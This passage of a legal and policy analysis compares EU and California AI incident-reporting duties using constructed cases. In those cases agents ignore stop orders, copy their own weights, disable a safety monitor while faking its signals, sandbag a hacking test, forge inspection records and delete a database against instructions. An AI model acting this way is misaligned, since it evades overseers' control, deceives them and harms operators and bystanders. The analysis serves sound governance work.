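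| 8. An agent gives a hotel false inspection records | 3×10^26 | No | Yes | Italy; none |
| 9. An openly released model evades its operator and keeps a robot arm moving | 3×10^26 | No | Yes | Denmark; a broken wrist |

The next table gives the answer under each duty and the element that decides it.

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Triage system | Not reportable: no harm | Not reportable: not a general-purpose model | Not reportable: not a frontier model |
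| 2. Hiring agent | Reportable: discrimination on a large scale | Reportable: same harm | Not reportable: too little compute, no injury |
| 3. Power outage | Arguable: other EU reporting laws may take over | Reportable: irreversible disruption | Not reportable: no injury, loss under $1 billion |
| 4. Copied weights | Not reportable: no high-risk system | Arguable: the Code lists it, the Act does not | Not reportable: no injury, no deception |
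| 5. Disabled monitor | Not reportable: no high-risk system | Not reportable: no listed harm | Reportable: deception of the developer |
| 6. Poor test result | Not reportable: no high-risk system | Not reportable: no listed harm | Arguable: a test score may not be a control |
| 7. Deleted database | Not reportable: no high-risk system | Arguable: data may not be property | Not reportable: no injury, loss under $1 billion |
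| 8. False inspections | Not reportable: no high-risk system | Not reportable: no listed harm | Not reportable: the model deceived a customer |
| 9. Robot arm | Not reportable: machinery has its own rules | Reportable: serious harm to health | Reportable: loss of control with an injury |

### How certain the answers are

Official texts support only some of these answers. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement, and a substation out of action for years as an example of irreversible disruption. For California, Arnold and Llerena also conclude that three of the four categories require actual harm, so most of the events without harm would not be reportable.

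No court or authority appears to have ruled on the four arguable answers, or on whether deceiving a customer falls outside SB 53. Those answers rest only on the wording of the laws, which a court could read differently.

The OECD's distinction between incidents, which cause harm, and hazards, which only could cause it, allows a rough check. The hiring agent, the outage, the deleted database and the robot arm are incidents, and the other five events are hazards. Article 55 divides the events similarly, since it clearly or arguably requires a report on all four incidents but on only one hazard, the copied weights.

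There is no accepted standard for checking the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that published proposals for such systems differ, and even conflict, in design and policy goals.

### The hiring agent

A French supermarket chain tells its AI hiring agent to rank applicants by qualifications and experience. The agent starts to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which removes thousands of women from the list. The personnel department resets the criteria, but the agent goes back to its own.

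The department has lost control of the agent, but the agent's provider must report because the agent discriminated. The provider would have to report even if the agent had discriminated while following its instructions.

Having a recruiter approve each rejection wouldn't change this, because human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines (Mondaq, *EU AI Act: Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems*). A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category by using one agent to read CVs, another to score them and a third to send rejections. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, they count as a single system under the guidelines.

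The chain may itself be the provider. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose or by creating an agent that screens CVs. If the chain's personnel department had built the agent from an ordinary office assistant, the chain would have to report the discrimination to the authorities.

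The deadline is 15 days, but it might fall to two days if the agent discriminated in three countries at once. That depends on whether equal treatment at work is one of the "collective interests" that a widespread infringement must harm. The Commission's examples are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, but the list isn't exhaustive. A cautious provider would report within two days.

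The company that trained the underlying model has a separate duty under Article 55 because its model was involved in the discrimination. SB 53 doesn't apply because the model is below California's computing threshold. SB 53 wouldn't cover the event even if the model were larger, because unlawful rejection isn't a bodily injury.

### The power outage

A software firm sells the grid agent to a Portuguese electricity company as a way to reduce costs. When a substation overloads, engineers order the agent to stop sending power through it. The agent continues and destroys equipment that will take two years to replace.

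Marketing the agent as a way to cut costs probably doesn't keep it out of the high-risk category. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, and Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that a system can be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. The Commission gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently, which qualifies because a fault could cause an explosion. The firm could reply that, under the guidelines, classification under Annex III depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose.

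The next table changes one fact at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Changed fact | Article 73 | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Arguable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| The equipment survives and power returns within six hours | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The electricity company built the agent itself | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
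| The agent also systematically cuts off low-income areas | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| A man dies at home when his ventilator loses power | Arguable | Reportable | Arguable |
| The substation is in Switzerland | Not reportable | Arguable | Not reportable |

Whether Article 73 applies in the original case is arguable because the exception for critical infrastructure is disputed. The outage is exempt under the Commission's reading, but under the narrower reading it is exempt only if the software firm is itself subject to the NIS2 or CER directive.

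If the electricity company builds the agent, it is both the agent's provider and the grid's operator, so on either reading it doesn't have to report the outage under Article 73. If the agent also discriminates against low-income areas, the company has to file a report on either reading, because the exception never covers breaches of fundamental rights.

The death does not by itself make the event reportable under Article 73. On the Commission's reading, even a fatal failure of a grid system would be reported only to the authorities responsible for infrastructure and cybersecurity. In California, loss of control that causes a death is reportable, but the developer could argue that the power cut killed the man and that the loss of control was too remote a cause.

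Under Article 73, the provider would have no one to notify about the Swiss substation, because it must report to the member state where the incident occurred and Switzerland isn't a member state. Article 55 doesn't say where an incident has to happen.

The answers are less certain if several agents cause the outage together. For example, two companies' electricity-trading agents could each work as their providers described, but overload the substation by reacting to each other. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination.

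Each provider in the electricity example could say that its agent hadn't malfunctioned. The Commission's test of causation would be easier to meet, since the overload wouldn't have happened without both agents. The OECD's definition covers harm from "one or more AI systems", while the AI Act refers to "an AI system". The draft classification guidelines treat linked agents as one system, but only if they coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, which the agents of two competing companies may not do.

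### The copied weights

A frontier model copies its weights to a rented server in the Netherlands. It leaves the developer's logs intact, and staff delete the copy two hours later.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including" self-exfiltration. Under the Code's glossary, as published by the Future of Life Institute, "including" introduces the minimum that a term covers, so a signatory can't argue that a particular self-exfiltration was too minor to be a serious breach. The glossary also classifies self-exfiltration as an insider threat, alongside sabotage by disgruntled employees.

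But the glossary doesn't make clear whether a breach that causes none of the Act's listed harms is a *serious incident*, so it is arguable whether Article 55 applies. Article 73 doesn't apply in any version of this event.

| Changed fact | Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Arguable | Not reportable |
| The developer hasn't signed the Code | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| The model comes from a new training run and has never been on the market | Arguable, but weaker | Not reportable |
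| The model erases the transfer from the logs | Arguable | Probably reportable |
| A criminal uses the copy to attack a hospital and a patient dies | Reportable | Reportable |

A developer that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's definition to apply, and nothing on that list has happened.

The unreleased model is a harder case because of the Act's exclusion for testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The copied weights have left the test environment, but two hours on a rented server can hardly have affected the market. If the copy had attacked a Dutch company, the Commission would have a stronger argument for applying the Act.

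Erasing the transfer from the logs is the only change that makes the event reportable in California without an injury. The model would then have deceived its developer to defeat the developer's monitoring. The developer would still have to judge whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it would struggle to deny this if its risk assessment had assumed that the model couldn't copy itself unnoticed.

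A much more harmful escape can fall outside the same category if the model acts openly. In September 2026, Soares reported that Google had said a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope. A model that breaks into another company's systems because it misunderstood the rules hasn't necessarily deceived its developer.

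### Three cases of deception

The disabled monitor, the poor test result and the false inspection records all involve deception without harm. Neither European duty covers any of them, and the result under SB 53 differs for each.

In a hypothetical case, a developer's coding agent is fixing a slow program when it switches off the monitor that watches every agent with access to the model's weights. It then sends the security team false signals that the monitor is still running. The developer's risk assessment had relied on that monitor. The agent deceived its developer during ordinary work and defeated a safeguard against a catastrophe, so the event meets all the conditions and the developer has 15 days to report it. If the monitor had only recorded how often employees used the office printers, the developer could reasonably have decided not to report the event.

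The poor test result is a less clear case. Suppose the model solves 20% of the hacking tasks, and engineers later find that it can solve 75%. The developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any score above 50%. The engineers also find written reasoning in which the model planned to stay below that limit.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because the researchers designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. The higher score is good evidence of increased risk, since it puts the model in a more dangerous category. But the developer could argue that the second test demonstrated this risk and that the deception only delayed its discovery. It could also dispute that the test was a control, although the result determined which safeguards the model needed.

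The developer would have an even better defence without the written reasoning, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly by openly refusing them, which isn't deception.

Suppose a hotel uses an AI agent to book annual inspections of its fire alarms, and the agent enters false certificates instead. SB 53 doesn't cover this, because the agent deceived a customer and not the developer. The definition of deception in the EU's Code of Practice is wider and covers false beliefs "in others", but only if the model produces them systematically. Either way, the definition matters for the developer's risk assessments and doesn't create a duty to report.

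If a fire then broke out, the alarms failed and a guest was seriously burned, the event would be reportable under Article 55. Under SB 53, it would be arguable whether the hotel had lost control of the agent, because the manager could have switched it off at any time but the false certificates gave him no reason to.

### The deleted database

A Belgian furniture wholesaler asks its AI office agent to clear out old test files and tells it not to touch the live database. The agent deletes the database and every backup. Lost orders and repair work cost the wholesaler €2 million.

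Article 73 doesn't apply because the agent has no high-risk purpose. Under Article 55, the model's developer must decide whether this is serious harm to property. Most of the factors in the Commission's draft on Article 73 favour a report, including the scale and monetary value of the harm (added in a footnote). The draft's threshold of 5% of the purchase price makes little sense for a database that the wholesaler built itself. The main doubt is still whether data count as property.

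California's law has the opposite problem. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but the loss would have to be several hundred times larger.

The customer's business could make it clearer whether the EU rules require a report. If the agent had permanently deleted a hospital's patient records, the deletion might count as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and the developer could then have two days to report it.

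### The robot arm

A Danish furniture workshop downloads an openly released frontier model and runs it on its own computers to control a robot arm. When the operator presses stop, the model switches to a second network connection and keeps the arm moving. The arm breaks a worker's wrist.

Article 73 most likely doesn't apply because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of its scope. Article 55 does apply, because open release doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk. The Commission interprets serious harm to health to include temporary impairment of a bodily function, so a broken wrist qualifies.

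Under California's SB 53, open release makes the duty to report clearer. The developer can't argue that it kept control of the model, because it couldn't cut off the workshop's access. It might argue that it had no control to lose, but the law doesn't say that the developer must be the one who loses control.

In practice, the developer may never hear of the accident. It has no logs from the workshop's computers and no contract with the workshop. The media searches that the Code requires might turn up a newspaper article about the worker, but SB 53 doesn't require any searches.

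If the workshop's model had been trained with 5×10^25 operations, only the European duty would remain.

### One event, several reports

Three companies could have to report the power outage with the ventilator death. In the following timeline, the agent destroys the substation on the morning of Monday 2 October 2028 and the man dies that afternoon. The electricity company and the software firm know the cause the same day. The model's developer learns of the outage, the death and its model's role on the morning of Thursday 5 October.

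| Due | Who reports | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Electricity company | Early warning under NIS2 and notification under CER |
| 4 October | Software firm | Article 73, if the exception for infrastructure doesn't apply |
| 5 October | Electricity company | Incident notification under NIS2 |
| 7 October | Model developer | First report to the AI Office under the Code |
| 8 October | Model developer | New York and Illinois, if their laws apply |
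| 20 October | Model developer | SB 53, if the loss of control caused the death |
| 5 November | Electricity company | Final report under NIS2 |

The electricity company must also tell the software firm about the incident, within 24 hours according to the Commission's interpretation. The software firm has two days to report the infrastructure disruption and ten days to report the death, so it would normally cover both in one early report. If another person's life were still in imminent danger when the developer learned of its model's role, SB 53 would also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

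The AI Office may therefore hear from the developer three days after the Portuguese authority hears from the software firm, and the two reports may describe the cause differently. The software firm must also tell the authority before it changes the agent in a way that could hide the cause. The Code requires the developer to keep records, but Commitment 9 doesn't stop it from updating the underlying model, so an update on 6 October could change the agent's behaviour before investigators examine it.

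The hiring agent incident requires fewer reports. The agent's provider reports to a French authority and the model's developer reports to the AI Office, normally within 15 days of learning about the incident. If one company had built both the model and the agent, the AI Office would receive both reports. The company could probably send a single document, provided it satisfied both sets of rules. Under the Code, the company could also add similar incidents from the reporting period to its first report, such as discrimination by the agent at several employers.

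For the robot arm, the developer has 15 days to report under both the Code and SB 53, but the Code's period may start earlier because a reasonable suspicion is enough to start it. If New York's law applied, its 72-hour deadline would be the shortest of the three.

The disabled monitor requires no European report at all, but it could require one in each of the three American states.

### Harm without loss of control

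Loss of control affects these answers much less than harm does. The four harmful events can be changed so that people keep control. The hiring agent discriminates while following its instructions, the grid agent obeys the engineers but miscalculates the load, the office agent deletes the database because of a badly worded request, and the robot arm misjudges a distance, hits the worker and stops on command. The only answer that changes is that the robot arm accident is no longer reportable under SB 53.

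None of these events would be reportable under any of the three duties if people lost control but prevented the harm. For example, a personnel officer might notice the new criteria before the agent rejects anyone, engineers might disconnect the grid agent in time, the wholesaler might restore its database from a backup, and the robot arm might miss the worker. Some of these events could still require a warning about a risk or a report under NIS2.

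The triage system is already such a case. The hospital may have to warn the provider and the authority that the system is dangerous, but nobody has to file an incident report. Building the system on a frontier model wouldn't change that. The model's developer would mention the episode to the AI Office only as background to a later incident that did cause harm.

When no one is hurt, whether an event must be reported depends heavily on concealment. Of the nine constructed events, the disabled monitor is the only one without harm that clearly requires a report. If the coding agent had switched off the same monitor but recorded this accurately in a log that nobody read, its developer would have lost the same safeguard but had nothing to report under any of the three duties. Because the events are constructed, they don't show how often each kind occurs.

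## Should a report be triggered by harm or by the model's behaviour?

Behaviour is the better trigger for the few companies that train frontier models, as long as the first report is short and the law describes the behaviour in terms that engineers can check. Harm is easier to defend as the trigger for high-risk systems, because far more firms sell them and authorities couldn't read a report on every malfunction.

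### The case for waiting until harm occurs

A duty to report a model's behaviour is harder to enforce than a duty to report harm. A death or a power cut leaves evidence outside the company. A hospital records the death, for example, and a prosecutor may later be able to prove that the company knew of it and didn't report it. If a model tampers with a log inside the company, perhaps only the company knows. A duty to report such behaviour therefore falls most heavily on companies that would have been honest without it.

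Requiring reports only after harm also keeps their number down. Models often cheat on tasks or ignore an instruction without causing harm, and an authority that received a report of every case would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

Harm-based triggers also don't penalise a developer for testing thoroughly. Suppose two developers have models that are equally prone to escape. One runs 100,000 tests, reads the transcripts and finds 50 escapes. The other runs 1,000 tests and finds none. Under a behaviour-based trigger, the more careful developer files 50 reports and looks more dangerous. Neither would have to report under a harm-based trigger until an escape injured someone.

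Industry groups made a broader version of this argument against SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, objected that developers would spend their resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

### How clear is harm, and how useful is a late report?

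A harm-based trigger is often harder to apply than its defenders assume. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the AI Act's fundamental-rights category can't work as a trigger until someone has listed all the relevant obligations, decided what infringes each one, and worked out which signs of infringement a developer could find in its own data. California's numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk are much easier to apply, but they leave out moderately severe harm, such as the paper's example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

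The paper cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers IT failures at financial firms, as a middle way. The Act's thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and a cost above €100,000. Lawmakers could define reportable behaviour in the same way, for example as an agent entering an outside system without permission or continuing to run for more than ten minutes after an order to stop. An engineer could check both against the logs without deciding whether the model had deceived anyone.

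The value of a report also depends on when it arrives. An authority would investigate deaths from a blackout even without a report, though a report may identify the software that caused the blackout. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law limited to deaths and massive damage gives the government little information it wouldn't otherwise have.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a report by The Guardian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor, so a harm-based rule would probably not have required a report. Yet the government lost several weeks in which it could have checked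 its systems for other intrusions.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first decide what a threshold is meant to achieve. Harm is a sensible trigger if the aim is to punish companies or compensate victims. SB 53 is instead supposed to produce evidence about a technology that nobody fully understands, and for that purpose a near miss can be as informative as an accident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that most policy definitions of an AI incident still require actual harm, although some broader ones include events that could have caused harm.

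### Reporting what changes the picture of risk

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. Their candidates are events that:

- nobody expected
- indicate advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking
- reveal a failure of safety or security

Either loss of control or deception would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. This would settle the dispute over the Hugging Face breach, which fits all three descriptions whether or not the agents deceived OpenAI.

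"Unexpected" is the vaguest of these terms. Models often surprise their developers, and a company that had predicted every kind of misbehaviour in writing could claim that nothing surprised it. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency write detailed rules and revise them, so that it could drop a type of event once people understand it well. That would work better than a fixed list, but California's legislature has been reluctant to delegate such decisions. While narrowing SB 53, it removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

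They would limit the burden by asking for little at first. When a full report would get in the way of containing an incident, the company would send a simple notice and add the details afterwards. The company could report less urgent events periodically, and the law could let it combine and anonymise those reports.

Two escapes can look alike in a one-paragraph summary, but a model that escapes through a misconfigured network connection is less alarming than one that finds a previously unknown flaw. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a good report on the Hugging Face breach would answer, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper. They include how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the task gave the models, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public versions, and how much effort it took to stop the models. SB 53's form has no questions on these topics.

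Answers to such questions could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public-records requests. For reports about the internal use of models, Cal OES must also restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. Lawmakers could apply that rule to all detailed incident reports. But Arnold and Llerena also want states to share more with the federal government and close allies, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A short first report reduces this risk because it contains little sensitive information.

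### OpenAI's request

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI mainly asked for monitoring during training and evaluation. Engadget quotes a further request for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from "circumventing internal security controls".

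A duty to monitor to a minimum standard would help with the problem of the two developers, because the second could no longer avoid reports by not looking. Without such a duty, a behaviour-based trigger gives a company a reason to keep poor logs, since it can't report what it never noticed. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them.

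OpenAI's wording would be a narrow trigger for reporting. It covers only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, so it leaves out an agent that switches off its own developer's monitoring. It also doesn't cover models already in use. The wording provides for monitoring but not reporting, so legislators would still have to add a duty to report the findings to Cal OES.

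Critics suspect that the request serves OpenAI's own interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks it could protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. The request could also improve OpenAI's standing with regulators and investors after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the article, doubts that competitors could absorb such costs as easily.

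This criticism is fair for monitoring and security, since both need engineers and computing power. It is weaker against a wider reporting duty, because a short report costs little and SB 53 applies only to developers that can afford an enormous training run. A better reason for suspicion is that the proposal covers only the type of incident that had already become public and leaves out misconduct inside the developer's own systems, which outsiders are least likely to discover.

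### The federal definition

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reproduces the agencies' definition of an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for defining the agents' task or ensuring human oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

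The definition requires neither harm nor deception. Its examples include agents that contact outsiders without permission, make unauthorised payments or move machinery. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys instructions a hacker planted on a web page.

The table applies SB 53 and the three alternatives to events that injure nobody. "Yes" under OpenAI's proposal means the developer would have to monitor for such an event. The federal practices don't oblige anyone to report.

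| Event | SB 53 today | Arnold and Llerena | OpenAI | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a hacking test break into Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A released model openly copies its weights to a rented server | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| An internal agent disables a safety monitor and hides it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same agent disables the monitor but logs this accurately | No | Yes | No | Yes |
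| A model deliberately does badly in a hacking test | Arguable | Yes | No | Arguable |
| An office agent obeys a hacker's planted instructions | No | Arguable | No | No |

The federal definition comes closest to covering loss of control itself. A developer can apply it by comparing what the agent did with what it was allowed to do, and both should be on record. "Significant" is vague, but it sets a much lower bar than "materially increased catastrophic risk". Excluding hijacked agents could delay reports, since engineers may need weeks to find out whether an agent was following planted instructions. A law could address this by requiring a report unless the developer has evidence of an attacker.

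### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation has two reporting channels, one of which is mandatory. Aircraft operators must immediately tell the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, about any event on a set list, even if everyone lands safely. The list includes flight control system failures and in-flight fires. Nobody has to show that the event increased the risk of a disaster, because the regulators made that judgement when they wrote the list. An AI law could similarly list failed shutdowns, escapes from a sandbox and disabled safety monitors.

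The other channel is voluntary. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA doesn't punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before adding them to its database. The FAA can't use a report against the person who filed it, unless it involves an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally, reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

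Frontier AI would produce far fewer reports. If ten developers each had 80 losses of control in a year, roughly the number that California says OpenAI admitted, Cal OES would receive 800, or about three per working day. The number would depend heavily on how the law counts incidents, but grouping events with the same cause into one report would keep it manageable.

The comparison with aviation fails mainly on immunity. The FAA's waiver protects a person who made an honest mistake in the cockpit. An AI developer is a company, and its incidents can follow from business decisions, such as resuming a test after several warnings. Immunity for the company could excuse the conduct that a regulator should examine. Protecting the engineers who report makes more sense. California's expert panel has recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters'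 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Anonymity also works less well for AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report of an unusual escape may identify the company. The lessons may also go out of date sooner, because airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades while developers replace their models within months.

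The federal practices also include a voluntary channel, through which companies should share incidents and near misses with centres at NIST and the NSA after filing any mandatory reports. NIST is a plausible counterpart to NASA because it doesn't punish companies either. But the document doesn't address legal privilege, according to National Law Review, so a company worried about lawsuits may share very little.

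### Who would read the reports?

More reports don't help an agency much if it can't assess them. The AI Office's enforcement unit is small, and Cal OES is an emergency-management agency that has only recently started to deal with frontier AI.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, describes how incident information is sorted as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It starts from a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. Reports of dangerous model behaviour would ease it by giving lawmakers evidence before a disaster. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a first step and expects further laws.

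Some of its contributors have since moved to the organisations it concerns. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic. Chen's move gives Cal OES someone who has studied the problem in detail, but the two moves also show how small the pool of experts is.

An agency could sort reports by urgency. Staff would read a report the same day if the model was still out of control or other companies had the same weakness, and review contained incidents in batches. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors could gather the facts. However, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them. The state's panel therefore suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies.

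### Changes under discussion

As of late November 2026, California is the most likely of the three regimes to change its trigger. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation had also called for a lower threshold.

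The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous models. It also recommends cutting the reporting deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting" into law.

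The simplest amendment would delete the words "causing death or bodily injury" from SB 53's loss-of-control category. The category would then most likely cover the Hugging Face breach, but its scope would depend much more on the undefined term "loss of control". An agent that obeys a stop command five seconds late might then be reportable. Adopting something like the federal definition at the same time would avoid this.

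The shorter deadline wouldn't help if the trigger stayed the same. For the Hugging Face breach, discovered on 20 July, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July instead of 4 August, but OpenAI would still have needed to decide whether the breach was reportable. Two days is also very little time to establish whether a model deceived anyone and what that reveals about catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena favour more relaxed deadlines for many events of this kind. A brief notice within 48 hours and a full report weeks later would allow both early notification and time to investigate.

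The federal government may already be demanding reports. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a Turkish news report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies on 10 October to report runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face consequences. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up murder report, and that it had waited more than two months to tell them. TRT Haber calls the instruction binding but cites no statute, and the practices federal agencies published six days later were voluntary.

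Congress could also remove California's trigger. A bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (July 2026). If such a law covered incident reporting, it would suspend SB 53's reporting requirements, including any improvements made to them.

In the EU, the main pending document is the Commission's final guidance on Article 73. It could settle whether power grid operators report under other laws, or how large a breach of fundamental rights must be to be reportable. It can't make near misses reportable. That would require amending the Act, because its definition of a serious incident requires harm.

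Australia may move to a behaviour-based trigger sooner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 45 provisions on general-purpose AI in Australia, only two of which concerned serious incident reporting. After the Services Australia case, the government agreed to consider mandatory reports that could cover both improper model behaviour and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents.
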